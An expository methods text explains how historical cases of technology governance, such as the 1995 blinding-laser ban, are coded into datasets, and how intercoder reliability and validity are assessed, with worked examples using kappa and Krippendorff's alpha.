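# Coding variables and building datasets of past technology governance cases

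## How a history is turned into a row of data

Datasets of past technology governance are tables that record how people tried to control earlier technologies, such as poison gas, nuclear weapons and lasers. Each row is one case, and the columns hold its features, such as when the rule came in, what it forbade and whether it worked. Researchers fill the cells by coding, which means reading texts about a case and choosing a value for each feature from a fixed list. Political scientists have coded wars and treaties since the 1960s. Researchers in AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, treaties and voluntary rules that might steer AI, later adopted the method, mostly because AI has only a short history of its own to learn from.

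A well-told history usually explains a single case better than a table can, but it gives little idea of how typical the case is. A historian needs only one counterexample to disprove the claim that states never control a technology when they can't check on one another. Someone negotiating over AI would care about the milder claim that states rarely control such technologies. Testing that claim requires counting how many such technologies there have been and how many of them states controlled, then checking whether that share is lower than the share among technologies that are easy to check. Such a share is called a base rate, and finding it requires asking the same questions of many cases.

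Some evidence suggests that old cases from other fields carry over to AI. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, sorts governance failures by the pathway that led to them. Adding historical examples from outside AI raised accuracy on unseen cases from 0.75 to 0.83. But no agreed set of pathway labels existed, so the benchmark uses its own, and some of that gain may reflect consistent labelling more than any regularity in history.

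### From story to summary to table

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a good example because the case is short and a participant wrote it down. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) describes it from inside the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that campaigned for the ban. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal, but failed because most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. The ICRC then convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Governments' indifference began to fade in spring 1995, when Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a portable laser for sale with a leaflet that advertised injuring enemy eyes. The United States, the main holdout, changed its policy on 1 September. Six weeks later a conference in Vienna adopted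 the ban as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on new weapons. Doswald-Beck notes that no full official record existed and that she could not say how an evening of informal talks produced the final wording of one article.

The next stage is a structured summary, which answers the same questions for every case. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, did this for five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention. For each they asked what it was for, what powers it had, who governed it and what happened when a state broke the rules. The answers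 are still sentences, but a reader can compare them. Chemical weapons inspectors can launch an inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the accused state can't refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff that came to light only when scientists defected. From such contrasts, Wasil and colleagues concluded that verification mechanisms are essential.

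Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, read the record differently. They point out that several agreements, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 protocol against gas, have no formal verification regime. In their view, the important question is whether states can see by any means what their rivals are doing. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "verifiable". The gas protocol, which states largely kept to in the Second World War, was unverifiable if the term means that a treaty gives inspectors a right of entry, but verifiable if it means that rivals would notice a violation.

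Researchers write their coding rules in a codebook, which explains what each variable (each column) means and how to choose its value. Ideally, it uses operational definitions, which are stated as observable tests so that different people can apply them in the same way. In the codebook for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, the enforcement column records whether a body formally has enforcement powers, regardless of whether it currently exercises them over AI. This rule settles how to code a regulator that has strong powers but has never used them on AI, which coders would otherwise argue about.

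### One row, cell by cell

The last stage is the coded table. Scharre and Lamberth's, an appendix to their paper, has this entry for the laser ban:

| Era | Weapon | Year | Regulation or treaty | Legally binding? | Type of regulation | Successful? | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post–Cold War | blinding lasers | 1995 | CCW Protocol IV | legally binding | banned use | successful | avoid unnecessary suffering |

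Before filling in any cells, the coder has to choose what one row stands for, called the unit of analysis: a technology, a treaty, a negotiation, or a country in a given year. Scharre and Lamberth use something like "an attempt to regulate a weapon". In their dataset, submarines get two rows because states tried both to ban them and to regulate their use, while four regional treaties on nuclear-free zones share one row. Someone studying which states give up weapons would turn the laser protocol into more than a hundred rows, one for each state that joined.

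**Weapon.** The protocol on blinding lasers covers only lasers specifically designed, as at least one of their combat functions, to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. It doesn't cover range-finders or "dazzlers", which blind for a moment, although Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Its coverage of lasers aimed at optical equipment is less clear. She argues that a beam aimed at a pair of binoculars blinds the person holding them and does nothing to the binoculars.

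In the year column, the coder entered the year the protocol on blinding laser weapons was adopted. The protocol became law on 30 July 1998, the date of the ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998). Either year would work if the column were consistent, but it lists the Biological Weapons Convention under 1972, when it opened for signature, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under 1970, when it took effect. Subtracting these dates to measure how long governments took will introduce errors of two or three years.

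Coding Protocol IV as "legally binding" is accurate for the instrument, and the coder had to decide that the instrument was what counted. In March 2025, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had accepted the protocol, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' list *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. A yes-or-no column doesn't distinguish those states from the other 17 parties or from states that never joined the convention.

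The table lists the type of regulation as "banned use," which leaves out the ban on transfer. Austria pushed that ban through late in the talks for fear that a party would hand the weapon to a state outside the treaty. The entry also omits a dispute over production. Ten states wanted to forbid making the weapon, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive, and the production ban was dropped. This history is closer to what the claim about unverifiable technologies would predict, because states kept the part they thought they could agree on without inspectors and dropped the part that needed them. In the table alone, the laser ban looks like a clean counterexample to that claim because it worked without inspectors.

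**Successful.** Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when it restrains what states do, and add that success often lies on a spectrum. The early evidence that the ban on blinding lasers restrained states is good. During the Vienna conference the US Army received orders to stop its programme for a rifle-mounted laser, and Doswald-Beck had indications that Norinco had withdrawn its product. But the label doesn't show how much anyone gave up. Scharre and Lamberth say that no military has fielded the weapon partly because the prohibition is so narrow, and dazzlers do a similar job on the battlefield. There has also been little scrutiny since. At a 2022 UNODA webinar, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that fear of reopening the negotiations had made it hard for the CCW's members to discuss in depth how the protocol was working.

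Scharre and Lamberth's table gives the motivation for the treaty on blinding lasers as "avoid unnecessary suffering." That was the ICRC's reason, and it was a novel one. The ICRC had never before publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as a violation of international law, according to Carnahan in *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*. US military lawyers had concluded that deliberate blinding was legal and caused no unnecessary suffering, Human Rights Watch reported in 1995. When the Pentagon cancelled its laser, it described the decision as a chance to stop the proliferation of a dangerous new weapon. Scharre and Lamberth list two or three motives in some other cells, so they could have recorded this one too. Their choice to record the treaty's official purpose is defensible, but a reader who counts the motives in this column is counting official purposes.

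The variables also differ in the arithmetic they allow. Type of regulation is nominal. Its values have no order, so a coder can only count the cases with each value. Success is ordinal because "failed", "mixed" and "successful" have an order, but the step from failed to mixed may not be as big as the step from mixed to successful, so an average would mean little. The year is numerical, as the number of parties would be, so the difference between two values is meaningful.

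### Agreeing, and being right

Coders can go wrong by disagreeing with each other, or by agreeing on something beside the point. Intercoder reliability is how far people who code the same case independently assign the same values. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how one American state, North Carolina, made its AI policy, gives a small example with a language model as one of the coders. Two researchers each took 10 random documents and marked whether five components were present, which made 100 yes-or-no decisions, and 97 of them matched the model's. (Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts matches that chance would produce, was lower, at 0.81.)

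Validity is whether a code captures the concept it is meant to measure, and agreement between coders does not guarantee it. The drafters of the laser protocol faced this problem when they had to define "permanent blindness". The American delegation wanted a precise figure so that states could establish whether someone had violated the rule. The drafters chose visual acuity below 20/200, meaning that a person can't see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. A specialist in laser injuries, Professor Marshall, told delegates that this was the wrong test. Acuity measures blur, and the World Health Organization's thresholds owed much to its work on cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Delegates knew that the scale was a poor fit and did not measure loss of the visual field, but they kept it, alongside a description in words, because it was the only internationally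 recognised measure. Two opticians using the same chart would agree closely on a victim's score, yet a soldier who had lost most of the visual field but could still read the chart would not count as blind on that measure.

Coders will also rarely disagree about whether an agreement is "legally binding", but that code is a poor measure of how seriously states take a commitment. Scharre and Lamberth found that legal status had little to no bearing on whether agreements succeeded.

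### Famous cases and known endings

Researchers tend to start from cases they have already heard of, and a case usually becomes well known because it ended in a landmark treaty or a disaster. Nuclear weapons are the extreme example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is a systematic review of work that draws lessons for AI from that one domain. Two of the five cases in Wasil and colleagues are nuclear, and all five are agreements that states actually reached. Such a sample can help with designing an inspectorate, but it can't show what makes agreement possible, because it contains no failure to agree. To study that, a researcher needs a case universe, meaning all the cases that meet a stated inclusion rule, whether or not anyone tried governance or succeeded at it. The universe has to include negative cases, in which the outcome of interest could have happened and did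 not. Doswald-Beck mentions two in a footnote. During preparatory talks in 1994, Sweden proposed a protocol on naval mines and Switzerland one on small-calibre bullets. Both proposals received very little attention, and neither became a protocol. Scharre and Lamberth's table omits them, though it includes the failed attempts to ban submarines. The table lists only attempts at arms control, which Scharre and Lamberth call the exception among states, so a success rate calculated from it applies only to weapons that somebody tried to control.

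The other danger is hindsight coding, in which knowledge of how a case ended influences the values given to its causes. Everyone who codes the laser ban today knows that it held. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the desirability of control was high in this case, since militaries could get a similar effect from dazzlers. That is reasonable, but a coder working in January 1995 would have had other evidence to weigh. The United States opposed any protocol, China had expressed no view, and the US Army was about to buy a laser that could blind permanently at up to a kilometre. A more serious problem is that hindsight can make the coding circular. If coders judge a weapon's military value partly by whether armies gave it up, the dataset will show that armies give up weapons of low value, whether or not that is true. Scharre and Lamberth's observation that most successful bans concern weapons that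 are not particularly effective may well be correct, but hindsight coding would produce the same pattern by itself.

Written inclusion rules are a common remedy for problems in selecting cases. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, includes a case only if it was in operation as of 2026, had enough primary documents, and added variation on at least one of four axes, such as level of government. It excludes China's rules, with the stated reason that the author could not read the Chinese texts. Stating these choices lets readers dispute them. However, requiring documents favors famous cases, because they leave the most records.

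To limit hindsight bias, a team can have different people code the causes and the outcome, and give those coding the causes only documents from before the outcome. For the laser ban, the documents might stop at the January 1995 meeting of government experts. This method works badly for cases whose endings everybody knows. It also takes at least two people, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* acknowledges that most published structured comparisons of this kind have a single analyst.

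The simplest safeguard is a code for "unknown". Suppose a column asked whether anyone had used blinding lasers in battle before the ban. The ICRC's 1998 description of them as the first weapon since 1868 to be outlawed before deployment on the battlefield supports "no". Yet Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported the ICRC as saying that a US soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991 was one of the first known victims of such a weapon. A coder who has to choose between yes and no will leave one of these accounts out of the dataset. Scharre and Lamberth sometimes record uncertainty, as with "success unknown" for the weapons bans in ancient Indian law codes. A blank cell is no substitute, because a later analyst may read it as "no" or drop the case without noticing.

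## Measuring whether coders agree: the International Regimes Database

When one person codes every case, nobody can tell how much the data reflect the history and how much they reflect the coder's judgment. The usual check is to measure intercoder reliability, and one of the more ambitious attempts to do this for international agreements is the International Regimes Database (IRD), which covers treaties on issues such as whaling, acid rain and the ozone layer. Few of these treaties are about technology as such, but the researchers who built the database, like anyone who studies past technology governance, had detailed case studies that nobody could compare.

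### Cutting a regime into rows

In the mid-1990s, most comparative studies of international agreements covered three to five of them and none covered more than 15, according to *The International Regimes Database as a Tool* (Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues, 1996). Researchers had mostly picked cases for practical reasons, and each study defined its variables in its own way. Breitmeier and colleagues proposed one questionnaire for the whole field. Their unit was the regime, a set of agreed principles, rules, procedures and programmes that governs how states and others behave on one issue and may include several treaties. They planned to cover about 60 regimes by 2000, starting with the environment and moving on to security, trade and human rights. When *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Young and Zürn, 2006) reported the results, the database held 23 regimes, all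 environmental.

In the first trial runs, the team found it harder than expected to agree on what counted as one case. The codebook, Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues' *International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol* (1996), therefore puts a "precoding agreement" before the first question. In this agreement, the project team and the experts on a regime settled the regime's boundaries.

A regime normally begins when the parties sign its founding document. It ends if it stops operating and has no successor, or if the successor has different leading actors or a different definition of the problem, with principles at odds with the old ones. By this rule the North Pacific fur seal treaty counts as a single regime because, after lapsing during the Second World War, it resumed with much the same leading actors and principles. It ended when the United States failed to agree to an extension in 1984–85.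 The whaling regime also counts as one case because it never stopped operating, although its principles changed a great deal in the 1970s and 1980s.

The team divided regimes by component and by period. A protocol or annex counts as a separate component if it deals with a different subproblem, source of the problem, regulatory target or group of actors. A new period begins at a "watershed", when the regime's operation is interrupted, its principles or leading actors change significantly, or its scope grows significantly. Each resulting piece is called a regime element and is one unit of analysis. For example, the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database* lists six elements for the acid rain regime: two for the 1979 convention (1979–1982 and 1982–1998) and one for each of four later protocols (two on sulphur, one on nitrogen oxides and one on volatile organic compounds).

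This turned 23 regimes into 92 elements. The larger number helps with statistics, but the six acid rain elements share much of their membership and history, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Castro (2014) used the database to test whether treaties that treat some countries differently attract more members, and clustered the standard errors by regime to account for this overlap. Without that step, the results would look more certain than they are. Scharre and Lamberth's two rows for submarines have the same problem on a smaller scale.

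The database includes only regimes that were still operating in 1998, a gap that adding more coders cannot fix. The fur seal treaty, which the database's designers used to explain when a regime ends, therefore could not be in it.

### Two experts for each regime

The project recruited 46 experts, all well known for their research on particular regimes. In most cases one coder of a regime was a political scientist and the other a lawyer. They answered independently of each other, using knowledge from years of research. The questionnaire had 136 forms, each of which produced up to ten variables. Experts answered many of the forms separately for every component, period and major actor.

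Some of the questions had factual answers, such as when a treaty opened for signature or how many members it had. Others required judgement. The hardest asked whether a regime had caused a change, and Breitmeier and colleagues separated these from questions about whether the change had happened. A coder would record how the environmental problem had developed over a period, and then how much the regime had influenced it. Two coders can agree that pollution fell but disagree about why, and separate answers show which question they disagree on. In their 1996 paper, Breitmeier and colleagues advised users to treat the judgement variables with some caution, and noted that having two coders per case would allow some assessment of reliability.

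When two experts differed, the project kept both answers so that later users could see the disagreement. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, report that two experts coded each of 80 elements and one expert coded each of the other 12, which makes 172 rows. Because most elements appear twice, someone who treats the 172 rows as 172 cases will overstate how much evidence there is. Breitmeier and colleagues warn about this when they compare the statistical significance of their results with that of a smaller project.

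The two experts answered one question about whether a regime had more than one category of membership and another about whether members had different roles. When the experts disagreed, or the answers to the two questions did not match, Castro went back to the treaty text and decided. The most important source of disagreement was treaties whose parties can play different roles at different times, such as a country that imports in one transaction and exports in the next. Some coders treated this as differentiation, but Castro coded such treaties as having one category because every party can be on either side. Having two coders revealed that the codebook allowed both readings.

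Because the data include both sets of answers, users can calculate agreement for each question. This is more useful than one figure for the whole database, where a few dozen questions on which experts nearly always agree, such as the year of a signature, would hide poor agreement about causes. Coders within a project who agree may still share a slant. Where the IRD and another project differed over the balance of power in the same regimes, the IRD gave the states pushing for action a stronger position about 70 percent of the time.

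### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases coded by both coders that received the same value from each. But coders can agree without being able to tell cases apart. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a lesson for software researchers, gives the example of two people who label everything a "bug fix" and therefore agree 100 percent of the time.

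Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement. Pe is the proportion expected if each coder assigned values at random but used each value as often as they actually did. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each value and adding up the products gives Pe. The numerator is how much the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

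Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between different coders' codes for the same case. De is the average disagreement between all possible pairs of codes in the data, whichever case or coder they came from. If codes for the same case differ as much as codes picked at random, Do/De is 1 and alpha is 0.

Alpha is flexible because it can measure disagreement differently for each type of variable. For a nominal variable, such as the type of regulation, two codes are either the same (0) or different (1). For an ordinal variable, the penalty grows with the distance between the codes on the scale. This distance is the number of codes that lie between the two values, plus half the number at each end, and the penalty is the distance squared. Suppose coders gave out 10 codes of "failed", 10 of "mixed" and 20 of "successful". The distance from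 "failed" to "mixed" is 5 + 5 = 10, so the penalty is 100. The distance from "failed" to "successful" is 5 + 10 + 10 = 25, so the penalty is 625, over six times as large. Ordinary kappa would treat the two disagreements as equal, although weighted versions don't.

Alpha also works with any number of coders, because it averages over every pair of codes that a case received. If one of three coders skips a case, the other two codes still count. A case with only one code has no pair and drops out, as the 12 singly coded IRD elements would. Cohen's kappa is only for two coders who have both coded every case, and researchers with more coders often use a variant called Fleiss' kappa.

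An invented example shows how far apart these measures can be. Two coders judge whether states governed each of 20 technologies:

| | Coder B: governed | Coder B: not governed |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: governed | 2 | 2 |
| Coder A: not governed | 2 | 14 |

They agree on 16 cases out of 20, so Po is 0.80. Each coder said "governed" for 4 cases (20 percent) and "not governed" for 16 (80 percent). By chance, they would both say "governed" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the cases and both say "not governed" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so Pe is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

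For alpha, Do is 4 / 20 = 0.20. The pool has 40 codes, 8 "governed" and 32 "not governed". Of the 780 possible pairs, 8 × 32 = 256 are mismatched, so De is 0.328 and alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.328, or about 0.39. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa because it includes a small correction for sample size.

### Why a rare outcome lowers the score

Kappa is only 0.375 despite 80 percent agreement because few of the cases were governed. Two coders who each label four out of five cases "not governed" will agree on most cases by chance. If the same coders had agreed on 8 governed and 8 ungoverned cases and disagreed on the other 4, with each coder calling 2 of those governed, percentage agreement would still be 80 percent, but chance agreement would fall to 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.6.

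The low kappa is a reason for caution if the governed cases are the ones that matter. Of the six cases that at least one coder called governed, both coders agreed on only two, so a researcher who wants to know what the governed technologies have in common would get a rather different list from each coder. In the extreme case, if one coder never finds governance and the other finds it in 2 cases out of 20, they agree 90 percent of the time and kappa is 0. Rarity might not affect agreement on success among arms control treaties, but governed cases will usually be rare in a wider set that includes all the technologies nobody tried to control.

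The correction can also help interpret good results. In the North Carolina study, 97 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.81 imply that coders would have matched about 84 percent of the time by chance alone.

Some researchers dispute the correction for chance agreement. No one observes coders guessing, so kappa and alpha both estimate chance agreement from how often coders use each value. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff in a long-running debate, argues that the estimate should depend on how hard the task is, because almost every coder has to guess when a task is extremely difficult and almost every coder gets it right when it is extremely easy. On that view, if the 14 ungoverned technologies were obviously ungoverned, the coders were not guessing and the formula makes their agreement look too low. This seems a reasonable complaint about the number, but it doesn't apply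 to the six cases that were not obvious. Printing the four-cell table next to the statistic is the simplest way to serve both sides.

### Coding other people's case studies

The IRD's experts drew on their own knowledge, so two of them could disagree because one knew something the other didn't. A more common and cheaper design is the case survey, in which several coders, who need not be experts on the cases, read the same published case studies and fill in the same questionnaire for each one. When these coders disagree, they have read the same text differently.

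*Challenges and Opportunities in Coding the Commons* (Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers at Arizona State University spent nine months coding 69 case studies of commons, which are shared resources like fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They wanted to know which of the political economist Elinor Ostrom's design principles for managing commons, such as clear boundaries and graduated punishments, occurred together in successful cases. They had 57 questions and 18 coding teams, most with three members. Team members coded alone and then met to agree on a group answer.

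Coders worked from a list of questions that grew as they asked for clarification, without a formal codebook. The project team calculated reliability only after the coding was over, for the 60 cases and 13 coding teams that had enough data, in 11 groups of variables. They described the results as only slightly below 0.70, a level that many researchers consider acceptable. However, dividing their published totals by the 143 combinations of team and variable group gives a mean alpha of about 0.55. The average was 0.65 for clear boundaries and 0.43 for nested governance (whether activities are organised in several layers). The coding teams differed even more, from 0.33 to 0.73, though each had coded different cases and some of those may have been harder.

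Their results also show the rare-outcome problem. In 67 percent of cases, all three members of one team agreed on whether a commons was a success, but their alpha was −0.06. Six cases would give exactly these figures if 16 of the 18 codes were the same and the other two were lone dissents in different cases. Another team was unanimous in only 33 percent of cases but had an alpha of 0.29, because its members' answers were more varied. Either statistic alone would give the wrong impression of at least one team.

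Many case studies had been written for other purposes and also lacked some of the facts that the questionnaire asked about. Coders could mark a question as "missing in case" or "not applicable", and the researchers merged these codes before testing because both meant that the coder had found no relevant information. They also planned to calculate agreement without the missing codes, but there were so many that the calculation gave erroneous results. The published figures therefore count two coders as agreeing when both found no information. It is useful to know that coders agree that information is missing, but this doesn't show that they agree about the commons. A dataset with an "unknown" code should report agreement both with and without those codes.

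### How high is high enough

Researchers usually judge a kappa by a table of labels. The best known, published by the statisticians Landis and Koch in 1977, calls values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025), a university guide, uses the same bands but calls 0.41 to 0.60 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "moderate", so the two tables label a kappa of 0.7 differently. Krippendorff is stricter and recommends drawing conclusions only from variables with an alpha above 0.800, and tentative ones from 0.667 upwards. Nobody derived these thresholds from the consequences of being wrong, and methods textbooks have called them ad hoc.

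A more sensible threshold would depend on what the code is for. If a column only helps readers find similar cases, an alpha of 0.5 may be fine. Random coding mistakes in a column for a supposed cause, such as verifiability, tend to make its relationship with the outcome look weaker than it is. If the alpha for verifiability is 0.5, finding no relationship between verifiability and success is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

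Kappa is also unstable with only 20 or 30 cases. In the invented example, if coder B changes one answer so that both coders mark a disputed case as "governed", kappa rises from 0.375 to 0.57. If B instead withdraws one of the two "governed" codes that the coders shared, kappa falls to 0.14. Changing one answer in 20 cases can therefore put agreement anywhere from "slight" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

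The usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.87 for that kappa, and even this is rough because the sample is small. With 30 cases in the same proportions, the interval is −0.03 to 0.78. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take around 500 cases, far more than the number of technologies anyone has tried to govern by treaty. Teams can get steadier figures by coding more cases twice or by pooling similar questions, although pooling hides which question is unreliable. Otherwise, they should report the interval rather than rely on the label. For small datasets, a list of the disputed cases with the reason for each dispute is probably more useful than the coefficient.

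### Before and after discussion

Reliability statistics assume that coders record their codes independently, without discussing the items first. Many teams do discuss them, and then report that they resolved all disagreements. Agreement after such a discussion is necessarily 100 percent, so it doesn't show whether another pair of coders would reach the same answers.

The commons project kept its members' individual codes as well as the group's, which gives a rare view of what happens in these meetings. One coder's original answers matched the final group answer 97 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for two others. One coder swayed each of the other six more often than they swayed that coder. Ratajczyk and colleagues attribute this partly to some members arguing more forcefully and partly to some having kept better notes of the passages that supported their codes. Only better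 notes are a good reason for a coder's answer to prevail, and the final dataset doesn't show which answers prevailed for that reason.

Discussion is appropriate early on, when coders can practise on a few cases, compare answers and rewrite the codebook until they understand it in the same way. They can then code fresh cases separately. The commons team practised informally on three cases. But coders' understanding can change over a long project. After the coding was done, conversations among the coders suggested that several had begun to consider more than the listed outcome variables when judging overall success. Methodologists call this coder drift and recommend testing agreement at intervals to catch it.

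If a team needs one final answer per case, it can store each coder's original value, the agreed value, and the passage that settled any disagreement. It can then calculate reliability from the original values. The IRD keeps both coders' answers and never settles on one, which avoids the pressure to agree in a meeting but leaves each later user to do what Castro did.

### When coders share a source

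In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a software package for coding texts, Krippendorff explains that reliability matters because unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. Reliable data do not guarantee valid conclusions, however, as with the laser protocol's eye-chart test of blindness. One way to make data reliable is to define a concept so narrowly that nobody can miscode it. *Taming our wild data*, a discussion of coding in the study of language, recommends precise categories and smaller steps to raise agreement, but also says that reliability and validity are sometimes in tension.

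Two studies of the same commons literature defined success differently. Cox and colleagues, in 2010, counted a case as a success if the case study reported successful long-term environmental management. The Arizona State team later looked at the state of the resource, how users made decisions together and equity among them. It dropped the requirement of long duration because many of the case studies covered only a short period. A fishery that kept its stocks but cheated its poorest users could be coded differently under each definition. Either definition could produce a high kappa, so adding coders would not help to choose between them.

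Errors in the sources are harder to see. In a case survey all the coders read the same history, so if its author missed a secret programme, the coders will all miss it too and still agree with each other. Two people who read only the Red Cross's 1998 statement on blinding lasers would both miss the soldier reportedly blinded in 1991. Experts are less exposed to this problem because they know more than one account, but they are not fully independent. Two specialists on the same treaty have often read each other's work and may have interviewed the same officials.

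A team can test for this by giving its coders different histories of the same case. Agreement will probably fall, and comparing it with the agreement between coders who read the same history gives a rough idea of how much of the table depends on the choice of source. The test requires at least two independent accounts of each case. There are hundreds for nuclear weapons, but there may be only one for a technology that a government quietly abandoned.

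## Coding success and failure: tables of arms control agreements

The "Successful?" column in Scharre and Lamberth's appendix has no fixed list of values, which two coders would need in order to match. The column uses 19 different phrases across 44 rows, which run from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Twelve of the phrases appear only once. This doesn't matter to someone looking up a single weapon, but anyone who wants a success rate has to group the phrases into fewer values, and the rate depends heavily on how they do it.

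### Two rules for counting successes

The simplest approach is to code each outcome as yes or no. Under a strict rule, a row is a success only if the outcome cell reads "successful" with nothing added, while under a lenient rule it is a success if the cell describes any restraint, however partial or brief.

| Wording in the "Successful?" column | Rows | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "successful" | 13 | yes | yes |
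| "generally successful, with some exceptions" | 7 | no | yes |
| six other qualified successes, such as "adhered to in spirit" | 6 | no | yes |
| "mixed success" or "has had some success" | 3 | no | yes |
| "short lived" | 3 | no | yes |
| "collapsed in multipolar world", alone or after a Cold War success | 3 | no | yes |
| "failed" or "unsuccessful", with or without a reason | 6 | no | no |
| "success unknown" | 3 | left out | left out |

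Of the 41 rows with a known outcome, 13 (32 percent) count as successes under the strict rule and 35 (85 percent) under the lenient one. The classification of 22 rows, more than half, therefore depends on which rule is used.

The strict rule sorts the cases badly, even though it sounds more rigorous. When the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today. Because of those exceptions, the strict rule puts the treaty in the same group as the medieval church's failed ban on the crossbow. Japan's restrictions on firearms also don't count as a success under the rule, because their entry has a qualifier, "successful (lasted ~250 years)". Scharre and Lamberth themselves count the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful agreements, despite violations.

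The rows that pass the strict test are often easy cases. Five of the 13 keep weapons out of particular places: Antarctica, outer space, the moon, the seabed and the nuclear-free zones. Scharre and Lamberth note that bans on taking war into new domains have worked only where weapons there had little military value. States will fully comply with a treaty that forbids what they have little interest in doing. A single success column therefore combines whether states held back with why they did, while the International Regimes Database kept the two separate.

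The column also mixes complying with a treaty's text and achieving its purpose. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas but not the release of gas from canisters, a loophole Germany used in its early gas attacks in the First World War. This ban is coded as "failed". The 1868 ban on exploding bullets is coded as a kind of success because states kept to its spirit even after new technology made its wording outdated. The coder seems to have judged both cases by purpose, which is reasonable, but without a codebook a second coder could just as well have judged them by the text.

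The choice of rule also affects what the table shows about causes. Scharre and Lamberth's finding that legal status hardly matters holds under the strict rule, by which 11 of 34 legally binding agreements (32 percent) and 2 of 6 informal arrangements (33 percent) succeeded. Under the lenient rule, all 6 informal arrangements succeeded, compared with 29 of the 34 legally binding agreements. This is probably because an unspoken understanding that broke down after a month, unlike a broken treaty, leaves no text and so never enters the table. The cases that are listed can also be hard to classify. The table codes the end of Germany's saw-backed bayonet in the First World War as "tacit cooperation on the battlefield", but according to the main text, Germany withdrew the bayonet unilaterally after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it.

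### Which causes have a column

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control works best when states both want it and can make it work. How much they want it depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against its perceived horribleness, which covers needless suffering, harm to civilians and threats to stability or the social order. Whether they can make it work depends mainly on clear rules, states' ability to comply and to verify others' compliance, and how many countries must take part. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but they give their owners a decisive advantage, so states have kept them. Gas is useful too, because even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, but most states have judged that this isn't worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

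This theory builds on two lists by legal scholars. Sean Watts proposed six criteria that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Rebecca Crootof proposed eight that affect whether a ban succeeds. The table below compares both lists, as Scharre and Lamberth summarize them, with Scharre and Lamberth's own factors, and shows which factors have a column in the appendix.

| Scharre and Lamberth's factor | Watts | Crootof | Column in the appendix |
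|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | effectiveness; wide deployment | military utility; uniqueness | none |
| Perceived horribleness | wounds that fit existing medical care; disruptiveness; notoriety | unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate harm; public campaigns | motivation, in part |
| Clarity | – | narrow and clear terms | type of regulation, in part |
| Ability to comply | – | – | none |
| Ability to verify | – | – | none |
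| Number of countries needed | – | number and identity of supporters | none |
| Earlier rules on similar weapons | – | existing treaty | none |
| Newness of the technology | novelty | – | none |

Watts and Crootof agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. Neither list includes verification, so a dataset built on either could not be used to test whether verifiability matters. Watts thinks powerful states often try to restrain weapons that could upset the balance of power, but rarely succeed. Scharre and Lamberth count disruptiveness among the features that make states want control. Both views can be right, since disruptiveness could lead to more attempts and more failures. To test this, a coder would need separate columns for whether states attempted control and whether it succeeded.

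The appendix can't be used to test Scharre and Lamberth's theory, because four of their six main factors have no column and the other two are only partly covered. Legal status is the only suggested cause with a full column of its own. The evidence for the other factors is in their prose.

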